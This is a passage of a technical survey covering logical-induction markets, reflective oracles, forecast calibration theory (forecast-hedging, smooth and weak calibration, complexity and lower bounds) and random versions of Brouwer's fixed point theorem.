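This deals with one trader, but there are infinitely many polynomial-time strategies. Garrabrant and colleagues combine them all into a single trader. For each strategy and every positive whole number b, they make a copy that reduces its orders whenever it might otherwise lose more than b in total. They give the copy of strategy k with budget b the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. All the weighted copies together can lose at most 2, so if any one of them made unlimited profits, the combined trader would too. The market maker holds the combined trader's profit to at most 1, so no strategy can make unlimited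 profits at limited risk.

### What continuity costs the traders

A trader who wants to buy below 0.5 has to phase the purchase in, for example by buying nothing at 0.5, half a share at 0.495 and a full share at 0.49 or less. Traders can narrow this range from day to day, so they lose little by phasing in on most statements. In effect they see prices only to a finite precision, like the observer who cannot detect the errors of a defensive forecaster.

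The drawback appears in statements about their own prices. Suppose that for every day n there is a statement that is true exactly if its price on day n is below 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the n-th statement on day n approaches 0.8 as n grows. Each statement is either true or false, and anyone who knew the exact price could tell which, but the price is so close to 0.8 that no polynomial-time trader can profit from the difference. The share of true statements among the first n also comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often.

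Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not practical. They also prove that, for any method that meets their criterion, no program can calculate how long it takes until the price of a provable statement stays above 0.99, or any other level below 1. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given statement has a proof, which is impossible in general.

### Random answers at the threshold

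*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) deals with self-reference by randomising only where needed. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that programs can consult, in this case to ask whether a program M returns 1 with probability greater than a number p. M may flip coins and may consult the same oracle, even about itself. The oracle is *reflective* if it always answers yes when the probability is above p and always answers no when it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of yes.

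A program can query the oracle about whether it will itself return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below 1/2, the oracle must always answer yes, so q would be 1. If q is above 1/2, it must always answer no, so q would be 0. Both are contradictions, so q = 1/2, where the oracle is free to randomise. Allowing it to randomise there fills the gap in the jumping function, which then has a fixed point by Kakutani's theorem.

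The general proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, because there are infinitely many questions. We start with a table that gives each question a probability of yes, and each program a probability of returning 1. The map Φ sends this table to all the tables that follow from it by two rules:

- If the old table gives a program a probability above p, the new probability of yes for that program and p is 1. If the old probability is below p, it is 0, and if it is exactly p, any value is allowed.
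- The new probability for a program comes from running it for one step and looking up the rest in the old table. If the program starts by flipping a fair coin, for example, its new probability is the average of the old ones for the two ways it can continue.

Each rule allows either a single value or a whole interval, so the sets Φ assigns are convex. The graph of Φ is closed, because if a program's probability is above p in the limit of a sequence of tables, it is above p in all but finitely many of them. A table that belongs to the set Φ assigns to it describes a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives a tidier version of this proof.

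Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a game theory in which the other players are ordinary programs in each player's environment. Two deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly cannot play matching pennies, because whichever was going to lose would switch. With a reflective oracle, a player with two actions can query the oracle on whether the first has the higher average payoff, then choose its action according to the answer. The oracle's random answers produce the mixed strategies.

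In the crossing game, we can rescale the payoffs to 1 for going alone, 1/2 for waiting and 0 for a collision. If the second driver goes with probability 0.6, going gives the first driver 0.4 on average, so the oracle must tell the first driver to wait. If the second driver goes with probability 1/2, both actions give the first driver 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random. The same rule applies to the second driver, who can go with probability 1/2 only if the first driver does too. The only other consistent answers send one driver and make the other wait, which can happen in two ways, so there are three sets of consistent answers. They give the game's three Nash equilibria. In general, the players' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the players' questions, and some reflective oracle produces each equilibrium.

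Conversely, Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game from any n questions whose programs consult the oracle only about those same questions, at most B times each. The game has n(2B + 1) players with two actions each, and every Nash equilibrium gives reflective answers to all n questions. For ten questions with up to three consultations each, the game has 70 players. Nash's theorem is therefore enough to prove that the oracle exists for such finite sets of questions, and any method for finding Nash equilibria also finds the oracle's answers.

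## 2016 to 2026: one argument for random and deterministic calibration

A forecaster can get round the impossibility of calibration by drawing forecasts at random, or by being judged only by tests that pool nearby forecasts. For years the random and deterministic results had quite different proofs. Foster and Hart's *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, first circulated in 2016 and published in 2021, derives both from one rule, which is to choose each forecast so that its error will tend to offset the earlier errors, whatever happens. The minimax theorem provides the random forecasts and Brouwer's theorem the deterministic ones. If players in a game share the deterministic forecasts, they come close to a Nash equilibrium in almost every round.

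### Weak and smooth calibration

Kakade and Foster (2008) introduced *weak calibration* in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, first presented in 2004. Let w be a function that gives each forecast a weight between 0 and 1 and does not change too fast. The weighted error on each day is the outcome minus the forecast, multiplied by the weight of that forecast. A forecaster is weakly calibrated if the average weighted error over all days tends to zero for every such w.

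The algorithm divides the set of possible forecasts into small simplices, as in Sperner's lemma. Each corner v has a weight function that is 1 at v and falls linearly to 0 at the neighbouring corners, and μ(v) is the average weighted error so far. The algorithm maps each corner v to v + μ(v), extends this map linearly to the points in between, and announces a fixed point of the map as its forecast. At the fixed point, the weighted average of μ(v) over the surrounding corners is zero. The new error therefore cannot reinforce the old ones, and after T days the sum of the squares of the μ(v) is at most 9/T.

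An observer can turn these forecasts into classically calibrated ones by rounding them at random. If the announced probability is 0.8606, the observer uses 0.87 with probability 0.06 and 0.86 otherwise, so the average is 0.8606 and only the last digit is random.

Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, defined *smooth calibration*, which for each day compares the average weather with the average forecast over all days with similar forecasts. Suppose it rained on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. The classic calibration error is about 1/3. Smooth calibration averages over all 300 days, and it rained on 90 of them (30%), so the smooth error is almost zero. Foster and Hart showed that weak and smooth calibration are essentially equivalent. Their deterministic method runs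 a regression that predicts the weather from the forecast, then announces a forecast that equals the regression's prediction. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such a forecast exists.

Pooling has a drawback for people who act on the forecasts. A forecaster who alternates between 50.01% and 49.99% is smoothly calibrated against the rainmaker who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Suppose carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1 and getting wet is a loss of 2, so an umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 50%. A traveller who strictly follows this rule makes the wrong choice every day and loses 1.5 a day on average, while one who always carries the umbrella loses 1. A traveller whose probability of carrying it rises gradually from 0 at a forecast of 49% to 1 at 51% loses only about 1.005. Foster and Hart argue that people lose little by switching gradually,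 since both actions are about equally good near the threshold, and that people who do so need only forecasts that pass the pooled test.

### Hedging between two neighbouring forecasts

The simplest case of Foster and Hart's hedge is a rain forecaster who uses only the values 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. For each value, the average error e is the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast, minus the forecast. With N = 4, the record might look like this:

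| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 1 | +0.25 |
| 25% | 10 | 4 | +0.15 |
| 50% | 10 | 4 | −0.10 |
| 75% | 8 | 5 | −0.125 |
| 100% | 2 | 1 | −0.50 |

If the average error at some value is 0, the forecaster announces that value. Otherwise the error at 0% must be positive and the error at 100% negative, so two neighbouring values, here 25% and 50%, have errors of opposite sign. The forecaster announces 25% with probability 0.4 and 50% with probability 0.6, which makes the expected old error 0.4 × 0.15 − 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.

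To see how far a new error reinforces the old ones, we can multiply the two. If it rains, the expected product is

0.4 × 0.15 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.015,

and if it stays dry, it is

−0.4 × 0.15 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.015.

The weather makes no difference because the old errors average zero. The rest comes from the distance between the two forecasts. Each is 0.125 from their midpoint, and the average size of the old error is 0.12, so the product is at most 0.125 × 0.12 = 0.015. If the forecaster had announced 25%, the product on a rainy day would have been 0.1125.

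To bound the calibration error, multiply the square of each average error by the number of days with that forecast, and let X be the total. If a forecast with n days and average error e gets a new error u, X changes by

2eu − e² + (e − u)²/(n + 1).

Over T days, the last term adds up to order log T for each forecast value, which is negligible next to T. The hedge keeps the expected value of eu to at most 1/(2N) times the expected size of e, so the first two terms add up to at most |e|/N − e² on average, which never exceeds 1/(4N²). In the long run, X/T is therefore at most about 1/(4N²). The calibration error is an average of the sizes of the errors, so it is at most the square root of X/T, or about 1/(2N). With N = 50, this bound is 1%.

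No method can guarantee a smaller error on the same grid. If it rains at random on 1% of days, the nearest forecasts with N = 50 are 0% and 2%, and both are off by one percentage point. A variant of the procedure that hedges total gaps instead of average errors has a weaker bound of order 1/√N.

Foster and Hart suggest that the simplicity of the hedge may help to explain why so many published forecasts are well calibrated. For example, FiveThirtyEight reported that, of 107,962 events it had given a 10% chance, 9% happened. Foster and Hart do not claim that such forecasters hedge consciously.

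### Three theorems

With more than two kinds of weather, a forecast is a point in a compact convex set C in m dimensions. Let f(y) be an m-dimensional vector recording the past errors of forecasts at or near y. If the forecaster announces y and the outcome is x, the new error is x − y. The dot product f(y)·(x − y) is negative when the new error points against the old ones, so the forecaster wants to choose y so that the product is at most zero, or nearly so, for every x in C. Foster and Hart prove three theorems about when this is possible.

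If f is continuous, there is a single point y in C with f(y)·(x − y) ≤ 0 for every x in C. For any point z, let ξ(z) be the point of C closest to z. Because C is convex, ξ is continuous, and (z − ξ(z))·(x − ξ(z)) ≤ 0 for every x in C, since otherwise a small step from ξ(z) towards x would give a point of C closer to z. The map x ↦ ξ(x + f(x)) is continuous from C to C, so by Brouwer's theorem some y satisfies y = ξ(y + f(y)). If z = y + f(y), then ξ(z) = y and z − ξ(z) = f(y), so the inequality above becomes f(y)·(x − y) ≤ 0 for every x in C.

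At such a point y, either f(y) = 0 or y lies on the edge of C and f(y) points straight out of it. Foster and Hart trace this result to Philip Hartman and Guido Stampacchia in 1966. The result also implies Brouwer's theorem. For a continuous function g from C to itself, we apply the result to f(x) = g(x) − x and set x = g(y) in the inequality. The squared distance between g(y) and y is then at most 0, so y is a fixed point.

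The theorem puts no restriction on the values of f, so it gives a short proof that Nash equilibria exist. Let C be the set of combinations of mixed strategies, and let f(y) list what every action of every player would earn against the others' strategies in y. If x differs from y only in one player's strategy, then f(y)·(x − y) is what that player would gain by deviating. The theorem gives a y for which this gain is never positive, so y is an equilibrium.

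The second theorem allows f to jump. Let D be a finite grid such that every point of C is less than δ away from a point of D, and let f be any function on D. Then there is a probability distribution over points y of D for which, for every x in C,

the average of f(y)·(x − y) is at most δ times the average length of f(y).

The proof uses a zero-sum game. The opponent chooses a point x from a second, finer grid, and the forecaster chooses y from D. The forecaster's loss is f(y)·(x − y) − δ₀‖f(y)‖, where δ₀ is the greatest distance from any point of C to D. If the forecaster knows the opponent's mixed strategy, it can choose a y within δ₀ of the average of x, which makes its expected loss at most 0. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster also has a mixed strategy that keeps its expected loss at most 0 against every x on the finer grid. If that grid is fine enough, the difference between δ₀ and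 δ covers the error for points x between grid points.

The distribution needs at most m + 3 points, because the inequality depends only on the averages of m + 2 numbers, namely the m coordinates of f(y), the product f(y)·y and the length of f(y). By Constantin Carathéodory's theorem from the early twentieth century, any average of points in k dimensions is also an average of at most k + 1 of them.

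These points may be far apart. Suppose f(0.2) = −1 and f(0.8) = 1, so days with a forecast of 20% have been drier than forecast and days with a forecast of 80% wetter. If the forecaster draws one of the two forecasts with equal probability, the average of f(p)(x − p) is ½(−1)(x − 0.2) + ½(x − 0.8) = −0.3 for every x, so the new error tends to reduce the old ones.

The third theorem gives a local distribution, again for any f on D. It satisfies the same inequality and has at most m + 1 points, all within δ of a single point z. The proof smooths f, much as von Neumann smoothed the choices in his lemma. For each x in C, let F(x) be a weighted average of the values of f at grid points within δ of x, with weights that fall to zero at distance δ. F is continuous, so by the first theorem there is a point z with F(z)·(x − z) ≤ 0 for every x. The weights that make up F(z) are the required distribution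 over grid points y. To check the inequality, we split f(y)·(x − y) into f(y)·(x − z) and f(y)·(z − y). The average of the first part is F(z)·(x − z), which is at most 0. The second part is at most δ times the length of f(y), because y is within δ of z. Only the average of f(y), which has m coordinates, must be preserved, so Carathéodory's theorem reduces the number of points to at most m + 1.

If f jumps, the small error may be unavoidable. On the interval from 0 to 1, let f be 1 below 1/2 and −1 from 1/2 upwards, like the bets of the discontinuous Skeptic. For x = 1/2, the product f(y)(x − y) is the distance from y to 1/2. Its average is 0 only if y is always 1/2, but then the product for x = 0 is 1/2. So no distribution of y brings the average down to 0 for every x, although a mix of two points close to 1/2 can bring it as close to 0 as we like.

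### Three kinds of calibration

To get deterministic forecasts, we choose a list of continuous weight functions w₁, w₂ and so on whose values at each forecast add up to 1. Let Gᵢ be the sum of all past errors, each multiplied by the weight wᵢ of its forecast, and let

f(y) = sum over i of wᵢ(y)Gᵢ.

Since f is continuous, the first theorem gives a forecast y with f(y)·(x − y) ≤ 0 for every x. The new error adds wᵢ(y)(x − y) to each Gᵢ. The sum of the squared lengths of the Gᵢ therefore grows by at most d², where d is the largest distance between two points of C, because the cross term 2f(y)·(x − y) is at most 0. After T days no Gᵢ is longer than d√T. For rain forecasts d is 1, so over a million days the weighted errors add up to at most 1,000 for each weight function, or 0.001 per day.

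Foster and Hart call a forecaster *continuously calibrated* if the average weighted error tends to zero for every continuous weight function. They achieve this with one infinite list of weight functions from which we can approximate all the others. Continuous calibration implies weak and smooth calibration. The earlier methods had to fix in advance a target accuracy and a limit on how fast the weights change, or restart from time to time with stricter values.

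Classic calibration treats each forecast value on a grid separately, and f(y) is the average error on the days when the forecast was exactly y. This f need not be continuous, so the forecaster draws the forecast from the distribution in the second theorem. By the calculation with X, with δ in place of 1/(2N), the long-run calibration error is at most δ.

If the forecaster uses the third theorem instead, the error bound is the same and all possible forecasts on a given day lie within δ of one point. Foster and Hart call this *almost deterministic* calibration. An opponent who knows the forecast to within about δ still cannot spoil the forecaster's calibration.

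The classic case uses average errors because totals give too weak a bound. A grid with spacing δ in m dimensions has on the order of (1/δ)^m points. The bound from totals is δ times the square root of that number, so it does not shrink with δ when m ≥ 2.

### Leaked forecasts

Foster and Hart call a forecast *leaky* if the opponent learns it before acting. A leak does not harm a deterministic forecaster, because the inequality in the first theorem holds for every x, including one that the opponent chooses after seeing y.

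In the other two theorems, the inequality holds only on average over the draw. In the example with five forecast values, a rainmaker who sees the draw can make it rain after 25% and keep the day dry after 50%. The expected product of the old and new errors is then 0.4 × 0.1125 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.075, instead of 0.015.

One kind of leak is a fixed reaction, in which a forecast of y always leads to the outcome g(y) for some continuous function g. When forecasts are near y, outcomes are near g(y). Calibration requires the average of these outcomes to be close to y, so g(y) must be close to y for almost all forecasts. The forecaster therefore finds approximate fixed points of g without knowing g. In the earlier election example, where each extra point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the result, a continuously calibrated pollster would almost always forecast close to 52.5% after enough elections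 in which voters react the same way. This partly answers the objection that a pollster needs to know how the public will respond, although few pollsters can forecast thousands of such elections.

### Nash equilibrium in almost every round

In Foster and Vohra's model, players use separate, randomly drawn forecasts, and the frequencies of their action pairs approach correlated equilibria over time. Kakade and Foster showed that a shared deterministic forecast leads to Nash equilibria, and Foster and Hart give a shorter proof using continuous calibration.

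Before they start, the players agree on a continuously calibrated method. In each round it produces a forecast c, which lists one mixed strategy for each player. Every player then plays a smoothed best reply to c, meaning one that varies continuously with c and earns within ε of the highest possible payoff. Let β(c) be the combination of these replies. Players need to know only their own payoffs. The proof has three steps:

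1. The forecasts are calibrated for the actions the players actually take. By the law of large numbers, the average of these actions over many rounds is close to the average of the mixed strategies β(c) from which the players draw them. So the forecasts are also calibrated for the mixed strategies.
2. In rounds with similar forecasts, the players use similar mixed strategies, because β is continuous. If β(c) were far from c, the average strategy in all the rounds with forecasts near c would also be far from c, and calibration allows this only in a vanishing share of rounds. So in almost every round β(c) is close to c.
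3. Let x = β(c) be the combination played in such a round. Since x is close to c and β is continuous, β(x) is close to β(c), which is x. So each player's strategy in x is nearly as good as a smoothed best reply to x itself, and x is an approximate Nash equilibrium.

The share of rounds in which the players' mixed strategies form an ε′-equilibrium tends to 1, for every ε′ above ε.

In matching pennies, suppose the shared forecast is that both players show heads with probability 0.6. With the smoothed replies described earlier, which switch between 0.475 and 0.525, the first player shows heads for certain and the second shows tails. If this forecast came up often, it would be too low for the first player and too high for the second every time. To be calibrated, the forecasts therefore have to be near 1/2 almost all the time, where the replies agree with them.

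The argument fails if each player gets a separate forecast. The method might then be calibrated for each player's strategy while the combinations vary from round to round, and the average of many different replies can match a forecast that no single reply matches. Players who run the same randomised method with private draws will get different forecasts, but a public draw would give them all the same one. Foster and Hart connect this with an informal law, due to Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, that some coordination must come from either the equilibrium, as with a traffic light, or the process that leads to it.

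The theorem does not show that play settles on one equilibrium. Kakade and Foster point out that the players may switch between equilibria forever. Foster and Hart note that calibration is not the only way to get this guarantee. Players could agree on a long list of strategy combinations and go through it in order, and each could use a special action to signal when their own part is a nearly best reply. Once everybody signals, they keep to that combination. This exhaustive search may take an extremely long time. Kakade and Foster's bound on the time their process needs also grows exponentially with the numbers of players and actions.

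### Why continuous forecasts are hard to compute

In *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (2012), Hazan and Kakade showed that any efficient method for making weakly calibrated forecasts could also be used to find approximate Nash equilibria of two-player games efficiently.

In each round, the method forecasts the pair of actions. Each player then plays a smoothed best reply, which averages the best replies to many small random changes of size δ in the forecast, and we draw the round's outcome from these replies. After T rounds, we pick one round at random, move its forecast to a nearby corner of a fine subdivision, and output the replies to that corner.

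As in the second step of the proof above, calibration keeps the forecast close to the replies. If the simplices of the subdivision have diameter ε, the average distance between the chosen corner and the replies to it is at most

calibration error + ε + 4ε/δ².

If the distance is γ, no player can gain more than 2γ + 2dδ by deviating from the output. A larger δ means more smoothing, which reduces the term 4ε/δ² but makes the replies less accurate, so Hazan and Kakade set δ to the cube root of ε. With ten actions and ε = 10⁻⁹, δ is 0.001, 4ε/δ² is 0.004 and 2dδ is 0.02.

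If the method could bring its calibration error below a fixed power of ε in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, a randomised algorithm could find approximate equilibria in polynomial time, and so solve every problem in PPAD. Few researchers believe this is possible. The result applies to deterministic forecasts when the required accuracy becomes finer as d grows. Hazan and Kakade left open whether classic calibration has an efficient algorithm.

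Foster and Hart describe a "minimax universe" and a "fixed point universe". In the minimax universe, forecasters choose their forecasts at random, use linear programming to achieve classic calibration, and lead players to correlated equilibria on average over time. In the fixed point universe, forecasts are deterministic and continuously calibrated, and they lead players to Nash equilibria period by period, but no fast algorithm for making them is known. The two universes are the same for a single yes-or-no event, because the minimax theorem and Brouwer's theorem then both reduce to the intermediate value theorem.

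The minimax side can also be hard, because the linear program has to handle every point of the grid, which grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. Until 2025 the known methods for classic calibration took exponentially many rounds, and some researchers conjectured that this was unavoidable. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025) refuted the conjecture. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) gives the number of rounds as d^(O(1/ε²)) for d outcomes and average error ε, which is polynomial in d for fixed ε. For an error of 0.1, the exponent is on the order of 100. If ε shrinks as d grows, the number of rounds is again more than polynomial. This method therefore does not show that randomness helps at the accuracy where Hazan and Kakade proved deterministic forecasting hard, because ε shrinks in this way in their theorem.

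### How small the smooth error can be

For yes-or-no events, there are fast deterministic methods, and researchers now know how the smallest possible error grows with time. The *smooth calibration error* over T days is the largest possible value of

sum over days t of h(pₜ)(xₜ − pₜ),

where pₜ is the forecast, xₜ is 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise, and h is any function with values between −1 and 1 that changes no faster than the forecast. In *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024), Qiao and Zheng used the minimax theorem to show that a forecaster can keep this error to order √T. They proved the same for the *calibration distance*, the total amount by which we would have to change the forecasts to make them perfectly calibrated.

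Their proof gives no practical method. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration* (2024) gives a simple one, which compares the real forecaster with an imaginary one who sees the weather before forecasting. Each day both choose between two neighbouring values on a grid with spacing 1/m. The two values are picked so that it has rained at least as often as forecast on past days with the lower value, and at most as often on past days with the higher one. The imaginary forecaster announces the higher value if it rains and the lower one if it stays dry. Each new error then offsets the earlier ones, so at each value the gap between the number of rainy days and the sum of the forecasts never exceeds 1. The real forecaster announces either value in advance, and so differs from the imaginary one by at most 1/m a day. The calibration distance is therefore at most T/m from these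 differences, plus m + 1 from the gaps at the m + 1 grid values. With m = √T this is 2√T + 1, or 2,001 over a million days.

Qiao and Zheng found that a forecaster can keep the smooth error against a fair coin far below √T by shifting the forecasts slightly away from 50% to offset past errors, so a fair coin does not give a lower bound of order √T. They proved a lower bound of order T^(1/3) with a more elaborate strategy for choosing the outcomes.

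In November 2026, Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, closed the gap with a proof whose ideas came partly from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. Their rainmaker keeps track of S, the number of rainy days so far minus the sum of the forecasts, and sets the chance of rain to

1/2 + S/(4r), where r = √T/3.

Over a million days, r is about 333, so if S is 100 the chance of rain is 57.5%. To bring S back towards 0, the forecaster has to announce more than 57.5%. These repairs are above 50% and too high on average. When S is negative, the repairs are below 50% and too low on average. The errors from both kinds of repair add up when weighted by h(p) = 1/2 − p, because the weight and the expected error have the same sign. If the forecaster makes too few repairs and S reaches r or −r, the rainmaker makes every remaining day rainy in the first case and dry in the second,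 so S can never move back towards 0.

Either way, the expected smooth calibration error is at least (9/155)√T, or about 58 over a million days, even if the forecaster randomises. This bound also holds for weather that is fixed in advance, provided the rainmaker knows the forecaster's method. The calibration distance is at least half the smooth calibration error. Smooth calibration error therefore grows like √T for the best forecaster, whereas for classic calibration error the exponent of T is known only to lie between 0.544 and 0.663.

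## 2013 to 2025: Brouwer's theorem for random vectors

The names "stochastic Brouwer theorem" and "random Brouwer theorem" refer to results about a function f(ω, x) that depends on a random state ω as well as on the point x. The aim is to find a point x(ω) for each state such that f(ω, x(ω)) = x(ω). The choice x must also be a random variable, which means that events such as "x is above 1/2" have a probability.

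Suppose a fair coin selects one of two functions on the interval from 0 to 1:

f(heads, x) = 0.2 + 0.5x and f(tails, x) = 0.4 + 0.5x.

The random fixed point is 0.4 after heads and 0.8 after tails. If we swap the two values, the distribution over points is still an even mix of 0.4 and 0.8. But f now sends both to 0.6, so each moves by 0.2, even though x and f both still average 0.6. Matching averages are therefore not enough here, because each point has to be paired with the right state.

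Brouwer's theorem for random vectors still needs continuity. If f(ω, x) is the jumping function from the first section in every state ω, no choice of x(ω) is a fixed point, even though the function has expected fixed points.

### One fixed point for each state

Antonín Špaček and Otto Hanš began to study functions of this kind, called *random operators*, in Prague in the 1950s, and a 1976 article by A. T. Bharucha-Reid made the subject better known. A continuous random operator is continuous in x for every state, and its value at each fixed x is a random variable. A continuous random operator that maps a compact convex set to itself has a random fixed point.

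Brouwer's theorem gives at least one fixed point in each state, but choosing one in every state does not always produce a random variable. Suppose ω is a random number between 0 and 1 and f(ω, x) = x in every state. Every point is then fixed, so any choice x(ω) satisfies the equation. Some sets of numbers are so irregular that they have no length. If x(ω) is 1 on such a set and 0 elsewhere, the event "x = 1" has no probability, so x is not a random variable.

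In one dimension we can take the smallest fixed point. Since f(ω, 0) ≥ 0, the smallest fixed point is above t exactly when f(ω, x) − x is positive for every x from 0 to t. Because f is continuous in x, this happens exactly when there is a whole number k such that f(ω, q) − q is at least 1/k for every rational number q from 0 to t. This condition combines countably many events, so it is also an event and has a probability. In higher dimensions, general *measurable selection* theorems guarantee a suitable choice of fixed point.

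### Operators on whole random processes

A random operator computes its value in state ω from x(ω) alone. Ponosov (2022), in *A fixed-point theorem for local operators with applications to stochastic equations*, points out that this definition excludes most of the interesting stochastic differential equations, which describe quantities under continual random disturbance, such as share prices. A solution is a fixed point of an operator that contains an Itô integral, which adds up the effects of the disturbance over time. The disturbance is usually too irregular for an ordinary integral along each path, so the Itô integral is defined as a limit of finite sums of random variables.

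Ponosov therefore works with *local* operators. An operator is local if, whenever two inputs agree on some event, their outputs also agree on that event. The Itô integral is local. Ponosov's main theorem is about random paths and gives only a *weak* fixed point, which may need randomness that the original model lacks. If there is at most one weak fixed point, however much randomness we add, then the fixed point exists in the original model.

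In finite dimensions, Ponosov's stochastic Brouwer theorem needs no extra randomness. It applies to the set of all random vectors whose value in each state lies in a compact convex set assigned to that state. Every local operator from this set to itself has a fixed point if it is *continuous in probability*, meaning that if the inputs are very likely to be close together, the outputs are too.

### Random vectors as points

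*Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem in (L^0)^d* (Drapeau, Karliczek and colleagues, 2013) treats each random vector as a single point in a space where random variables play the role of numbers. L^0 is the standard symbol for the set of random variables. The corners of a simplex in this space are random vectors, and its points are weighted averages of the corners, with weights that may also vary with the state.

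With a single coin toss, a random variable is a pair of numbers, its values after heads and after tails, which we can draw as a point in the plane. A random weight can differ between heads and tails, so the two coordinates are averaged separately. A compact set that is convex with random weights is therefore a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, possibly shrunk to a segment or a point. A diagonal segment is convex in the ordinary sense but not with random weights.

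We can also *glue* two random variables x and y by taking the value of x after heads and that of y after tails. A function f respects gluing if it sends the glued variable to the gluing of f(x) and f(y). Each coordinate of the output then depends only on the same coordinate of the input, as with a local operator. With two states, f is therefore a pair of separate functions, and the ordinary Brouwer theorem applies to each.

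Tu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *A new complete proof of the random Brouwer fixed point theorem*, prove a general theorem for any number of states. Let G be a nonempty set of random vectors in d dimensions with four properties:

- G is convex with random weights.
- Gluing members of G together on countably many separate events gives another member of G.
- Some random variable r is at least as large as the length of every member of G, although r may differ from state to state.
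- G is closed, so it contains the limits of its sequences.

Then every continuous function from G to itself that respects gluing has a fixed point.

The theorem requires the function to respect gluing and the set to be convex with random weights. Work by Tadeusz Dobrowolski and Witold Marciszewski in 1997 implies that the theorem fails for continuous functions that do not respect gluing. In 2021, Ponosov found a counterexample in which the set is convex only with ordinary weights.

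### Replacing compactness

Suppose the state is an infinite sequence of coin tosses, and let xₙ be 1 if the n-th toss is heads and 0 otherwise. These variables all lie between 0 and 1, but any two of them differ by 1 with probability 1/2, so no subsequence converges. The set of random variables between 0 and 1 is therefore not compact, although it has all four properties above. The last step of the classical proof from Sperner's lemma does not carry over, because it needs a convergent subsequence of approximate fixed points.

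Yuri Kabanov and Christophe Stricker found a way round this in 2001, in a note on mathematical finance. Their *randomised Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem* allows the subsequence to depend on the state. Every bounded sequence of random vectors then has a random subsequence that converges with probability 1. In the example, we can take only the tosses that come up heads. With probability 1 there are infinitely many of these, and their values are all 1, so the subsequence converges.

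Sperner's lemma needs a similar change, because the label of a vertex now depends on the state. Suppose we cut a triangle into four by joining the midpoints of its sides. The corners have fixed labels and each midpoint has two permitted labels, so the possible patterns of labels divide the states into at most eight events. In each event, the ordinary lemma gives a small triangle with all three labels. Gluing these triangles together across the events gives one random triangle, which may be a different piece of the original in different states. The same argument works for any finite subdivision, because it has finitely many patterns.

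As the subdivisions get finer, the corners of these random triangles get closer together, and a random subsequence of the triangles converges to a random point y. As in the classical proof, f does not increase the i-th weight at the corner labelled i, so in the limit it increases none of the weights of y, and f(y) = y.

Tu and colleagues instead subdivide the fully labelled triangle they have just found and look for the next one inside it. This step is wrong, because a fully labelled triangle need not contain a smaller one, even without any randomness. Suppose that f lowers the third weight everywhere in a small triangle, also lowers the first weight at one corner and the second at another, and raises the first two weights at the last corner. The corners then have labels 1, 2 and 3, but the triangle contains no fixed point, so a search that keeps subdividing it must eventually fail. The theorem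 still holds, because we can subdivide the whole original triangle more finely each time, as above.

### Which versions are equivalent

The 2013 paper already contained a random Sperner lemma, but only for the subdivision that joins each corner to the centres of the faces that contain it. Tu and colleagues find the lemma's proof complicated and hard to verify, though they do not identify an error in it. Tiexin Guo, one of Tu's co-authors, had published the general random Brouwer theorem with four colleagues earlier in 2025. Tu and colleagues call that theorem's proof "neither complete nor satisfactory" because it relied on the 2013 lemma.

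In 2013 Drapeau and colleagues had written that the connection between random operators and their own functions "is not entirely clear". A result that Ponosov published in the 1980s largely settles the question. If a local operator is defined on all random vectors and is continuous in probability, it comes from a random operator, so its value in each state depends only on the input in that state. Tu and colleagues use this to show that four theorems are equivalent:

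- the random Brouwer theorem for functions that are continuous in probability;
- Ponosov's stochastic Brouwer theorem;
- the theorem of Drapeau and colleagues;
- the older theorem that every continuous random operator on a ball has a random fixed point.

Their own theorem uses a different notion of continuity, which they thought was more general. *The random KKM mapping principle and its applications* (Guo, Mu and Tu, 2026) shows that the two notions coincide for functions that respect gluing. The 2025 theorem therefore also follows from measurable selection and Ponosov's result, without a random Sperner lemma.

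So for random vectors in finite dimensions, the new setting adds no results to those available from the older approach. It is more useful for *adapted* processes, whose value at any time depends only on what has happened so far. Ponosov notes that a local operator defined only on these processes need not come from a random operator, so choosing a fixed point in each state may not be possible. Most stochastic differential equations involve operators of this kind.

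Tu and colleagues show that Brouwer's theorem for random vectors is equivalent to a random version of a theorem by Karol Borsuk. In this version, no continuous function that respects gluing can send all the random vectors in a ball to its surface while leaving those already on the surface unchanged. *A transfer principle for second-order arithmetic, and applications* (2018) derives a random Brouwer theorem from mathematical logic, using a rule that turns theorems about ordinary numbers into theorems about random ones. In the resulting theorem, even the dimension can depend on the state.

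### Equilibria that depend on information

In a *conditional game*, strategies and payoffs are random variables that depend on what the players know when they choose. A *conditional Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies from which, with probability 1, no player can gain by deviating alone.

Suppose the two drivers at the crossing can both see whether the road is dry or icy. As before, going alone gives 1 and waiting gives 0, but a collision now gives −1 on a dry road and −3 on an icy one. If the other driver goes with probability p, going gives 1 − 2p on a dry road and 1 − 4p on an icy one. In one conditional equilibrium, each driver therefore goes with probability 1/2 if the road is dry and 1/4 if it is icy. Each state also still has the two equilibria in which only one driver goes, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 conditional equilibria.

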